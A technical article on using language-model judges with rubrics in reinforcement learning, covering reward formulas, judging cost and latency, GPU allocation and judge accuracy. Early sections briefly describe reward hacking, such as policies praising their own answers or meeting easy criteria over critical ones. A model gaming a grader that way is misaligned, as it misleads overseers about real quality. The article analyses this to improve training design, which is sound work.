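# The trade-off between judge capability and throughput in AI-assisted evaluation loops

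## The training loop and the models in it

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a question several times, a scorer rates the answers, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that was rated higher. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a short program that compares a number with the known result or runs a set of tests. Most questions people ask language models cannot be checked this way. The quality of medical advice, for example, depends on its accuracy, what it leaves out and how a patient would read it, and no such program can assess these. For such tasks, developers increasingly use a second language model, called the judge, to score the answers against written criteria.

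The first model learns from the judge's verdicts, so if the judge makes many mistakes, the model learns those mistakes. But a training run needs a great many verdicts, each of which takes time and money, so a slower and more careful judge means less training for the same budget. Often a third model rewrites the criteria as training goes on, which uses some of that budget too.

### One step, and what happens between steps

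Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a simple training loop in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and about 20,000 medical questions. The model being trained is usually called the policy. Each step draws a batch of questions, or prompts. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. Each response is called a rollout, a term that also covers the longer sequences of searches and other actions that an agent produces before it answers.

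Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging responses to it. The bicarbonate rubric gives a weight of 5 to using the right formula, 5 to recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 4 to explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. It also lists a fault, leaving out the danger of overcorrection, with a weight of −1. The judge, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, marks each rollout against the rubric. The marks yield one number per rollout, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy before the next batch so that rollouts like the high-reward ones become more probable.

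This cycle of sampling, judging and updating is the inner loop, and it runs at every step. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write the medical rubrics before training, using reference answers, and did not change them afterwards. Other developers add an outer loop, which changes the standard that the inner loop applies, because the policy changes during training and a rubric written in advance cannot list every bad habit that will emerge. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) mentions self-praise, in which a response says that its advice is highly relevant and the judge gives it credit for relevance.

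Training loops were nested in this way before rubrics were used. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes running ordinary training steps with a fixed reward model, then training the reward model further on the policy's newer outputs mixed with 10 per cent of older data, and then running more steps. In rubric-based training, a model called the rubric writer rewrites the criteria in the outer loop. The outer loop usually runs less often than the inner one, but it doesn't have to. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to search the web and write long research answers, and their rubric writer proposed new criteria at every step.

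GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini judged the rollouts against them. For each prompt at each step, the rubric writer runs once, reading all the rollouts together, while the judge has to evaluate every rollout on every criterion. A strong model is therefore much easier to afford as the writer than as the judge.

Papers use different names for these roles. Many call the judge a verifier or a grader, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses the terms "criterion evaluator" and "rubric generator".

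### From verdicts to a reward

A criterion normally takes a yes or a no. Positive weights belong to things that a response should do, and negative weights to faults, so that a yes on a negative criterion means that the fault is present. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1 as follows:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / (sizes of all weights)

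Suppose a rubric gives two criteria weights of 5 and 3 and a fault a weight of −2. A response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault gets a reward of (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If it committed the fault, the reward would be 5 / 10 = 0.5.

Rezaei and colleagues, like Shao and colleagues, use a slightly different rule. They add up the weights of all the criteria that the judge marks as present, including the negative ones, and divide by the sum of the positive weights. The same response then scores 5 / 8 = 0.625, or 3 / 8 = 0.375 with the fault. A response that meets no positive criterion and has the fault scores −0.25. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) clips such negative scores to 0. Gunjal and colleagues use no negative weights in training. They word faults as things to avoid ("the response avoids misinformation") and give these criteria a positive weight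 of 0.9, close to the 1.0 of an essential criterion.

All of these are weighted sums, so meeting some criteria can make up for failing others. In the example, a response that meets the weight-5 criterion but fails on everything else gets 0.5. So does a response that misses the weight-5 criterion, meets the lesser one and avoids the fault. If the first criterion was the correct dose and the second a clear layout, a clearly laid out response with the wrong dose could get the same reward as a badly laid out one with the right dose. A policy can therefore gain reward by meeting easy criteria instead of the critical one, even if the judge makes no mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this as an opening for reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

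Some designs depart from the plain sum. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, a confirmed fault cancels the credit for the answer and for the positive criteria instead of subtracting a few points. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from what they call implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This reduces the number of judgements from one per criterion to one per rollout, but it hides which criteria earned the rating. When the judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no, two criteria of equal weight can contribute unequally to the reward because, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out, the judge may separate good from bad by a wide margin on one and a narrow margin on the other.

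### From rewards to an update

A reward of 0.7 means little by itself, because some prompts are easy and some rubrics lenient. The training algorithm needs to know whether 0.7 is good for this prompt. An older method, proximal policy optimization, answers with a separate network, often about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops that network and compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt. The result is the advantage:

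advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.212, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of rollouts, which would give ±1.22. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of rewards among the things that affect the estimate.) The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the last rollout and lowers that of every token in the first, within limits on how far one update may move the policy. The two middle rollouts don't move the policy, even though the judge gave each of them 0.5, because their advantages are zero.

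The policy learns only from reward differences within a group. If the judge adds 0.1 to every rollout's score, the group mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. The two ways of dividing by the weights also produce the same advantages, because for any one prompt their results differ only by a shift and a scaling factor, and the advantage calculation removes both. Clipping at zero does affect the advantages, because it can give the same reward to a response that achieves nothing and to one that also commits a fault.

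Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as the much wider spread above, so a tiny difference, perhaps from one wrong verdict on a minor criterion, can steer the policy as strongly as a real difference in quality. The harmful errors are those that vary from rollout to rollout. If a judge wrongly credits all 16 rollouts with meeting a criterion, that criterion stops distinguishing them, but if it wrongly credits only four, training pushes the policy to write more like those four.

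When all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* (2025), which describes training on mathematics problems, reports that such groups become more common as the policy improves and solves more problems on every attempt. A judge can cause the same problem by giving nearly the same high score to everything, which is called reward saturation. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a project that trains a model to assess image quality, found that 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75 per cent) had no spread in rewards. *DAPO* addresses this by sampling until the batch contains only groups with some spread. In the image-quality project, this removed the empty groups but required 1.866 times as many rollouts and lengthened each pass through the data from 0.81 to 1.13 hours. When a language model does the scoring, it must also read the extra rollouts,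 including those the filter discards.

### Capability and throughput

Judge capability is how closely a judge's verdicts match those of careful human experts, or of a stronger reference judge, on the responses being evaluated. Judge throughput is the number of judgements the judge completes per unit of time on given hardware. Within one family of models, parameter count may serve as a rough guide to both, with larger models being more capable and slower, but it fails across families.

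Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on responses to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-OSS-20B, with about 20 billion parameters, agreed with the panel on 90.4 per cent of criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 30 billion, agreed on 61.9 per cent, and almost all of its disagreements were false credit, meaning that it judged a criterion to be met when it was not. The panel is imperfect, but its members' agreement with human graders was within the range found among human graders, and no plausible error in the panel would explain the 28-point gap between the two models.

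How often a judge agrees with a panel also depends on the responses it grades. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the same panel on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria but only 75.8 per cent of scientific ones. The responses also change during training, because the policy moves towards whatever the judge rewards, so agreement measured early in training may not hold later.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of speed. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token; the "A3B" in Qwen3-30B-A3B stands for roughly 3 billion active parameters. A small judge that writes a page of reasoning before each verdict can be slower than a large one that only answers yes or no. When a company offers a judge only as a service, outsiders often know neither its size nor its hardware, so they have to use the price per judgement as a proxy for throughput. Rezaei and colleagues, for example, plotted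 candidate judges by inference cost per sample and by AUC, a measure of how well a judge separates criteria that a response meets from those it does not, and chose GPT-4.1-mini as a compromise between the two.

The judge needs high throughput because each prompt can require many verdicts. The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues average 7.5 criteria, so grading 16 rollouts of a single prompt takes about 120 verdicts if the judge considers the criteria one at a time. Majority voting multiplies that number by the number of votes per verdict, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls its overhead and latency prohibitive during training.

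### How language models came to judge inside the loop

Judgement was scarce before language models were used as judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train game-playing programs and simulated robots on goals that people could recognise but not write down. Human judges were good enough but far too slow to assess the hundreds or thousands of hours of experience that training required. So people compared pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. People saw less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. They kept comparing clips throughout training, which stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

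*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced part of the human judgement with a model's. A language model read pairs of responses to harmful prompts and chose the better one according to a list of around ten written principles. This was partly so that developers could change the objective without the delay of collecting new human labels. Developers used the comparisons to train a preference model, which then scored responses during reinforcement learning. The model that applied the principles finished its work before the later training steps began, so it could reason at length without slowing them.

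Rubric-based rewards put a language-model judge directly in the training loop. The judge applies the criteria to each new rollout as training proceeds, without an intermediate preference model that needs less compute, so its speed directly affects how long each step takes. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* traces rubrics to the way developers gradually refined their prompts for judges, from a general request for a score to a checklist for each question. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, used such checklists for evaluation. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues were among those who used them as the reward itself, and they found that rubrics helped small judges most.

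Methods that revise rubrics during training followed within months, from Rezaei and colleagues in October 2025 and Shao and colleagues in November. By August 2026, Shan and Shao were treating self-evolving rubrics as a separate class. They warn that when the rubric and policy change together, the two can fall into feedback loops or the criteria can drift, and that these methods still depend on the model that evaluates the criteria.

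## What judging costs and how it slows a training step

### Counting the work

The number of verdicts in a training step is the number of prompts times the rollouts per prompt times the criteria per rubric. With 64 prompts, 8 rollouts each and 10 criteria, that is 5,120 verdicts per step, or 5.12 million over a run of 1,000 steps.

The compute needed for judging depends on how many tokens the judge reads and writes for each verdict. Suppose that each training step produces 512 responses to be judged on ten criteria, that a prompt and response together take 1,900 tokens, and that each criterion takes 100. If every criterion gets its own call, the judge reads 2,000 tokens per call and 10.24 million per step, mostly because it reads each response ten times. If one call covers all ten criteria, the judge reads 2,900 tokens per response, or about 1.48 million per step. At one dollar per million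 input tokens, a run of 1,000 steps would cost $10,240 with separate calls and about $1,485 with combined ones.

Judging each criterion in a separate call can take nearly as little computation as judging them all in one call. A language model computes intermediate values for each token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. Prefix caching keeps these values in GPU memory and reuses them when another call begins with the same text. If each call puts the prompt and response first and the criterion last, the judge processes the 1,900 shared tokens once and then 100 new tokens for each criterion, again totaling 2,900 per rollout. If the criterion comes first, almost nothing can be reused, because reuse stops at the first token that differs. The stored values also take up memory, and a busy server may delete them before the next call arrives.

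Rollouts for the same prompt also share the question and the rubric. If the question takes 300 of the 1,900 tokens, a combined call that begins with the question and the ten criteria shares its first 1,300 tokens with the calls for the other seven rollouts. The judge then processes 64 × 1,300 shared tokens and 512 × 1,600 response tokens, about 0.90 million in all.

Shan and Shao make a similar comparison in general terms. A rubric of K criteria with R tokens each adds K × R tokens to the judge's input, and they describe this text as uncacheable, unlike a fixed list of principles that applies to every prompt. A rubric can't be reused across prompts, but GRPO has the judge apply each rubric to a whole group of rollouts, so every rollout after the first can reuse the cached text. Shan and Shao also estimate that scoring each criterion separately takes K times as long as one evaluation, which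 assumes that the calls run one after another. A server with spare capacity can run ten calls at once, which makes the wait much shorter without changing the amount of work.

A combined call can still return detailed labels. In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to shop online, query databases and handle objects in a simulated household. Their judge receives a list of 59 behaviours, such as repeating an action that has already failed, and names the few it finds in a rollout. With 1,024 rollouts per step, this takes 1,024 calls instead of the 60,416 needed to ask about each behaviour separately. They also cut each rollout to 16,000 characters, which limits how much the judge has to read but can hide part of a long rollout from it. The judge's labels help choose training data and guide the policy, but the reward comes from the environments.

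### Writing, and the size of the model

*RL in the Wild* (2025) describes how a conventional reward model scores a text in a single pass, without writing anything. A language-model judge has to write at least one token per verdict. In the example above, the judge writes about 5,120 tokens per step if it gives one-word verdicts and 256,000 if it gives 50-token explanations. If it reasons for 1,000 tokens before each verdict, it writes 5.12 million, more than three times as many as it reads in combined calls.

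Writing is also slower than reading. A model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, but it writes one token at a time, and for each new token the GPU has to fetch the model's active weights from memory. Figures in *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough estimate of how long this takes. An NVIDIA H800 GPU can fetch 3.35 terabytes per second, and the weights of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B take up about 15 and 61 gigabytes. On a single H800, each new token therefore takes at least 4.6 milliseconds with Qwen3-8B and 18 milliseconds with Qwen3-32B. If the smaller model reasons for 1,000 tokens, its verdict takes at least 4.6 seconds, while the larger one can read 2,000 tokens and answer in one word in about 0.15 seconds.

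A server can generate tokens for many verdicts in each pass over the model's weights, so judges differ less in verdicts per second than in time per verdict.

Reading a token is usually estimated to take two arithmetic operations per active parameter. The table applies this estimate to the example step on one H800, which Gao and colleagues list at 989.5 trillion operations per second.

| Judge | Separate calls, no reuse (10.24 million tokens) | Combined calls, or separate calls with reuse (1.48 million tokens) |
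|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, all active | 662 s | 96 s |
| 8 billion parameters, all active | 166 s | 24 s |
| 3 billion active parameters | 62 s | 9 s |

These times are underestimates, because no real server runs at its theoretical peak and the approximation leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones. The ratios between them are more useful. A 32-billion-parameter judge that reuses shared text processes the step's text faster than an 8-billion-parameter judge that doesn't. A developer whose large judge is too slow can therefore try rearranging the text in each call so that more of it can be reused, before switching to a smaller model.

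### From work to waiting

How long the judge works and how long training waits for it are different quantities. In the simplest schedule, the policy writes all its rollouts, the judge scores them, and only then does the update run:

sequential step time = generation + judging + update

The judge can also score each rollout as soon as the policy finishes it, while the policy is still writing others. If the judge has its own hardware, the ideal result is:

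overlapped step time = the longer of generation and judging + update

Suppose generation takes 60 seconds and the update takes 20. If generation, judging and the update run in sequence, a judge that needs 40 seconds gives a step of 120 seconds and one that needs 4 gives a step of 84, so making the judge ten times faster shortens the step by 30 per cent. If judging overlaps with generation, both judges give a step of 80 seconds, and the faster one saves no time. Any judge that finishes within the 60 seconds of generation gives the same step time, which leaves room for a larger judge model or a slightly longer explanation. If judging takes 90 seconds, the overlapped step grows to 110, and each second cut from judging shortens the step by a second until judging takes 60.

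Software for reinforcement learning often allows this kind of overlap. According to NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Gym, a toolkit for building training environments, the environment's server starts a verification function when an episode ends, and this function sends the final output to the judge. *Part II* (2025) describes a training system called ROLL Flash that manages each rollout separately, so the judge can score one while the policy is still writing another. *RollPacker* (2025) measured speedups of 1.48, 1.35 and 1.18 times on three models from computing rewards during generation instead of afterwards.

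*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports timings that can be used to check the formula. With rewards from simple rules, a step took 313 seconds, including 154 seconds to generate and score rollouts. Replacing the rules with a model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and judging in sequence lengthened the step by 79.9 per cent, to about 563 seconds, so the judge added about 250 seconds. With perfect overlap, the step would take those 250 seconds plus the 159 that didn't involve rollouts, or 409 seconds. The measured time with overlap was 449 seconds, 43.5 per cent more than with rules. Overlap removed almost half of the delay, but could not remove all of it because judging took longer than generation.

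With a different judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlapped step was only 7.7 per cent longer than with rules, about 337 seconds. Both judges have about 3 billion active parameters, so active parameter count can't explain much of the difference. The paper attributes the added time to serving efficiency, GPU allocation and scheduling as well as size. The faster judge may also give a lot of false credit, as a model of the same name did in the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues. A developer who chose a judge on step time alone could miss this.

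### The last rollouts, queues and limits

The overlap formula assumes that the judge always has rollouts to score and finishes in time. In practice, rollouts differ greatly in length. In a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, Gao and colleagues found that the longest response in each step was more than five times the average length, and at worst nine times. These long rollouts delay training, but a slow judge can catch up on the others while the policy finishes them.

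The judge can't start on the last rollout until the policy has finished it, so judging adds at least the time for one verdict to the generation time. A one-word verdict takes a fraction of a second on a server with spare capacity. Qwen3-32B running on a single H800 takes at least 18 seconds if it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Running more copies of the judge raises throughput but doesn't shorten the time for one verdict. To shorten it, developers have to split the model across several GPUs, reduce the amount of reasoning or use a smaller model.

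Even when a judge is fast enough on average, a queue forms if many rollouts finish close together. A judge that scores 10 rollouts per second needs about 51 seconds for the 512 in the example, which is less than the 60 seconds of generation. But if 300 of them finish in the last 10 seconds, the judge can score only about 100 in that time. Scoring the other 200 delays training by another 20 seconds.

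When the judge is a commercial service, the provider may also limit the number of requests per minute. At 3,000 requests per minute, 5,120 separate calls take at least 102 seconds, and 512 combined calls take about 10. Prefix caching doesn't help, because cached calls still count towards the limit. Shan and Shao also warn that network delays are unpredictable. They recommend local judges of about 1.7 to 3 billion parameters with precise rubrics, which they claim cut the delay to a fraction of a commercial service's without making the reward less accurate. The claim about speed is plausible, but they give no measurements to support the claim about accuracy.

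GRPO can't compute the advantage of any rollout in a group until the judge has scored all of them. In a group of eight, one call that is late, or that fails and has to run again, delays all eight rollouts.

Some methods make the wait longer because they need verdicts before the update can begin. *DAPO* discards groups whose rewards are all the same, so it needs every verdict in a group to determine whether the policy should generate a replacement. Wang and colleagues generate twice as many groups as they need and use the judge's labels to choose half for the update. Choosing takes less than a tenth of a second, but it can't start until the labels arrive.

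Gao and colleagues avoid waiting for the slowest rollouts by starting more than they need and stopping the rest once enough have finished. This made the rollout stage up to 1.62 times faster on mathematics tasks with tools. But the discarded rollouts are the slow ones, so a policy trained this way may see too few problems that need a long answer or many steps.

### Judging before the rollout ends

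A judge of text usually needs the complete response, but a judge of an agent that operates a computer can do some of its work earlier, because the agent spends much of its time waiting for a page to load or a program to react. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that works during these pauses.

The judge reads a sequence of screenshots and actions and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. Earlier judges put many screenshots into a single call. Wan and colleagues found that this made verdicts worse, even when the decisive screenshot was always included, but that adding the same number of tokens in the form of meaningless images did not. They split the task into four roles, all played by one model with 9 billion parameters. For each action, one role describes how the screen changed and another identifies the button or field the agent clicked, which together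 produce a written timeline. A third role reads the timeline and, if anything is unclear, picks a screenshot and asks a question about it, which the fourth answers. This can repeat for up to eight rounds before the judge gives its scores.

The first two roles need only the screenshots around a single action, so they can run while the environment carries out the next actions in the rollout. Only the questions and the final scores have to wait until the rollout ends. The training program sends screenshots and actions to the judge's server as they appear, in any order, and the server sorts them and schedules the work.

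Wan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with this judge in three settings: the Chrome browser, presentation software and an operating system. When all judging took place after the rollout, a round of interaction lasted 58.5 seconds on average. Of that, 18.3 seconds were overhead, meaning time that neither the agent nor the environment was using, and most of it was spent waiting for the judge. Starting the judging early reduced the round to 48.8 seconds and the overhead to 7.9. Overhead fell by 57 per cent but the round by only 17 per cent, because the agent and the environment still used about 41 seconds.

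Overhead fell most in Chrome, from 24.1 to 8.1 seconds, and least in the operating system setting, from 10.2 to 6.2. The whole round in the operating system setting became 7.4 seconds shorter, almost twice the 4-second drop in overhead, so the agent or the environment must also have been faster in that run. The averages are therefore a better guide than the figures for any one setting.

Starting the judge early does not require using a weaker one. On a test of 278 computer tasks, the 9-billion-parameter judge reached an F1 score of 74.2 per cent, where F1 combines the share of its positive verdicts that were right with the share of successful attempts it found. An existing judge based on GPT-5-mini reached 68.5 per cent. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 reached 77.9 per cent but cost about a hundred times as much.

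Policies trained with the new judge also completed 3.3 percentage points more of the held-out tasks (standard error 1.15 points) than policies trained with the programmed checks that came with the tasks. The size of the gain is uncertain because it was 5.1 points for one of the two trained models and 1.5 for the other, and each setting had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks.

### Dividing GPUs between policy and judge

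The overlapped step took 80 seconds on the assumption that the judge had its own hardware. Many developers have a fixed number of GPUs, so every GPU they give to the judge is one the policy can't use. Suppose they have 32 GPUs and generation takes 60 seconds on all of them, or 1,920 GPU-seconds. Judging takes another 640 GPU-seconds. If the work divides evenly across GPUs, 24 for the policy and 8 for the judge finish together after 80 seconds. With only 4 for the judge, judging takes 160 seconds. With 16, judging takes 40 seconds, but generation takes 120.

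Using all 32 GPUs for generation and then all 32 for judging also takes 60 + 20 = 80 seconds. Overlap saves no time if every GPU is already busy. A judge that needs less compute does help here. If judging needed only 64 GPU-seconds, the same 32 GPUs could finish both jobs in about 62 seconds. A strong judge adds no time only when it runs on hardware that would otherwise be idle or that was added for it.

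However, idle hardware is common. Gao and colleagues timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter agent on software engineering tasks. When nothing failed, a step took 366 seconds, of which 54 per cent went to generating the policy's output, 23 per cent to the update and 15 per cent to setting up environments. Everything else, including the reward, took about 8 per cent, so an instantaneous judge would have shortened the step by at most that much. In a run of this kind, they reserved four of 32 H800 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and these GPUs were busy only 7.4 per cent of the time because work arrived in bursts, when rollouts finished.

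They then tried running the judge on a cloud platform that adds and removes machines on demand, so that they rented computing power only when the run needed it. Their test used 16 GPUs for three mathematics runs, with eight reserved for updates. At first, four of the other eight generated rollouts and four ran the judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Moving the judge to the platform freed its four GPUs to generate rollouts too. The average use of the judge's GPUs rose from 6 to 88 per cent, and the time for the rollout stage fell from 158 seconds to 77. Sending a rollout to the platform took 0.01 seconds on average and 2.1 seconds at most.

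Twice as many GPUs were generating rollouts, which would explain most of that speedup by itself. The platform's machines are in addition to the 16 GPUs, so the test shows a better use of GPUs rather than a judge that needs less compute. The method also depends on the judge's weights staying fixed during training. If developers kept training the judge, they would have to send its new weights to the platform after each update.

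*RollPacker* puts the judge on the same GPUs as the policy. The policy needs most of the GPU memory, so at least half of the judge's weights stay in the computer's main memory, and the system copies them to the GPU one layer at a time while the GPU computes with the previous layer. This needs no extra GPUs, but the paper reports that the copying adds considerable overhead. A larger judge has more weights to copy, so it takes longer to run even when the GPU has computing power to spare.

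Reserved GPUs can also be too slow. Wang and colleagues ran their judge, Qwen3-32B, on a dedicated server with eight GPUs, and used 32 H100 GPUs for generation and updates. The judge labelled rollouts while the policy was generating others, but the average training step still took 252.9 seconds, including 63.0 seconds waiting for labels. An ordinary GRPO step without labels took 155.5 seconds. The wait for labels accounted for most of the difference. Another 30.6 seconds came from a second use of the labels, in which a copy of the policy that has seen them gives the policy extra guidance.

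A labelled step took 1.63 times as long as an ordinary GRPO step, and the judge's server added a quarter more GPUs. Counting all GPUs equally, a labelled step used about 10,100 GPU-seconds, double the roughly 5,000 for an ordinary step. Wang and colleagues say that their timings compare elapsed time, not total computing.

In this set-up, policies trained with the 32-billion-parameter judge did best overall. With everything else unchanged, a 14-billion judge kept most of the gain. An 8-billion judge gave consistently worse results, and waiting for its labels held up training for longer.

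Wang and colleagues don't explain why the smallest judge was slower. It may have written longer answers, or it may have had to retry more often because the program couldn't read the format of its answers. They had a separate procedure for retries with the usual judge, which had to retry on about 2 per cent of rollouts. The number of parameters didn't predict the wait, and a developer would have had to time all three judges to find this out. The result comes from one server and a judge that supplied labels rather than rewards, so it doesn't show that 8-billion-parameter judges are slow in general.

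### Rewards that arrive late

Even when generation and judging overlap, the GPUs that generate rollouts sit idle during the update. Asynchronous training removes this pause by running updates on separate GPUs while the policy keeps generating. The generating GPUs receive new weights from time to time, so the policy may have changed by the time the judge has scored a rollout. The reward then applies to the behaviour of an older version.

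The algorithm can partly correct for this. It weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the version that wrote it, and limits the effect of large ratios. If the limit is 1.2 and the current policy is already 1.5 times as likely to write a token, a high reward for that rollout no longer raises the token's probability. The limit keeps old rollouts from pushing the policy too far, but it also reduces the effect of the judge's scores for those rollouts.

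A slow judge makes rollouts older. If the policy updates every 80 seconds, and a rollout takes 60 seconds to write and 40 more to be judged, including time in the queue, at least one update happens before its reward arrives. Gao and colleagues set a limit on this age. With a limit of one, the system discards rollouts that the policy began more than one version ago, wasting the compute used to write them. *History Rhymes* (2025) lists such discarded rollouts among the weaknesses of fully asynchronous training, along with outdated rewards and the need to recompute stored values whenever the weights change.

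Allowing older rollouts wastes fewer of them, but the gain in speed is small. Gao and colleagues tried limits from one to six versions, and the best made a step at most 1.22 times as fast as a limit of one did. With a limit of two, a 32-billion-parameter policy improved faster at first but took longer to reach the target score, so they chose one as the default. With a limit of one, training was 2.05 times as fast as with a synchronous system that already computed its rewards during generation. Most of the available speed therefore came from letting rollouts be one version old, and loosening the limit further for a slower judge adds little.

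*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids old rollouts. Each rollout goes to the reward function as soon as it is complete and then into a queue, and the training GPUs start on the first results while the policy is still generating the rest. The policy gets new weights only when the whole batch is done, so every rollout in the batch comes from the current version. But the slowest rollout or verdict in each batch can again hold up everything else.

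Late verdicts cause a further problem when the loop revises its rubric, because the criteria may change while a rollout waits in the queue. If the judge scores some rollouts in a group with the old rubric and others with the new one, their rewards can differ even when their quality doesn't, and GRPO will train the policy on that difference. The training system therefore has to track the rubric version as well as the policy version, and use the same rubric for every rollout in a group.

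## How reliable model judgement is, and what size changes

A developer can measure a judge's speed in an afternoon, but measuring its accuracy takes longer because someone first has to establish the correct verdicts. Usually, experts or a panel of stronger models mark whether each response in a fixed set meets each criterion. The judge marks the same responses against the same criteria, and the developer compares the two sets of verdicts.

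### Measuring a judge on fixed responses

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of criteria on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict. It is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians marked 77 per cent of criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77 per cent of the time.

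Separate error rates for met and unmet criteria reveal a judge that always says yes. The false credit rate is the share of unmet criteria that a judge marks as met, and the false rejection rate is the share of met criteria that it marks as unmet. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so a judge that always says yes gets 50 per cent whatever the proportion of met criteria.

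Medical benchmarks such as *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026) use macro-F1 for the same reason. For each of the two verdicts, F1 is:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly given + missed)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Another common measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by luck if each gave their usual proportion of yes and no at random:

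kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The table applies these measures to three invented judges, each marking 100 criteria of which 80 are met.

| Judge | Raw agreement | False credit rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 80% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.44 | 0 |
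| Lenient | 86% | 60% | 2.5% | 69% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Even-handed | 85% | 15% | 15% | 85% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The lenient judge has the highest raw agreement, although it marks 12 of the 20 unmet criteria as met. If most criteria were unmet, raw agreement would instead make a strict judge look more reliable than it is.

Published error rates don't always use these denominators. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) quote 10.3 per cent false positives and 6.8 per cent false negatives for GPT-4o-mini, the weak medical judge that Mahmoud and colleagues tested. These add up to 17.1 per cent, the rate at which the judge disagreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, so they must be shares of all verdicts. The false credit rate among unmet criteria was therefore higher than 10.3 per cent.

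A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response, because most judges generate text partly at random. If each verdict has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, two runs agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of criteria. A judge that is wrong on 10 per cent of criteria but gives the same verdict in both runs on 98 per cent must therefore be repeating most of its mistakes. High agreement between runs does not prove that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always answers yes would agree on every criterion.

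Agreement between different judges has the same weakness. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), five judges scored responses with the original rubrics and with clarified versions. Clarifying the rubrics made the judges agree more with one another, but no more with people.

### Human disagreement as the yardstick

Experts disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. HealthBench compared its model grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. Agreement ranged from 55 to 75 per cent, both between the model and physicians and among physicians.

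Borgohain and Mariathas examined 60,896 of these physician verdicts, covering 29,511 cases that each consist of one response and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases. Pairs of physicians agreed about 78 per cent of the time, but because 77 per cent of labels were positive, they would have agreed about 65 per cent of the time by chance. Their kappa is therefore only about 0.38.

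Differences in strictness between physicians account for little of this disagreement. The identity of the physician explained 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, the criterion explained 15.8 per cent, and the rest depended on the case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked needed information or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

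Physicians disagree mostly on borderline responses and agree on clearly good or bad ones. A judge could therefore agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still be worse than a physician, if it made its mistakes on the clear cases. Macro-F1 doesn't distinguish mistakes on clear cases from disagreements on borderline ones.

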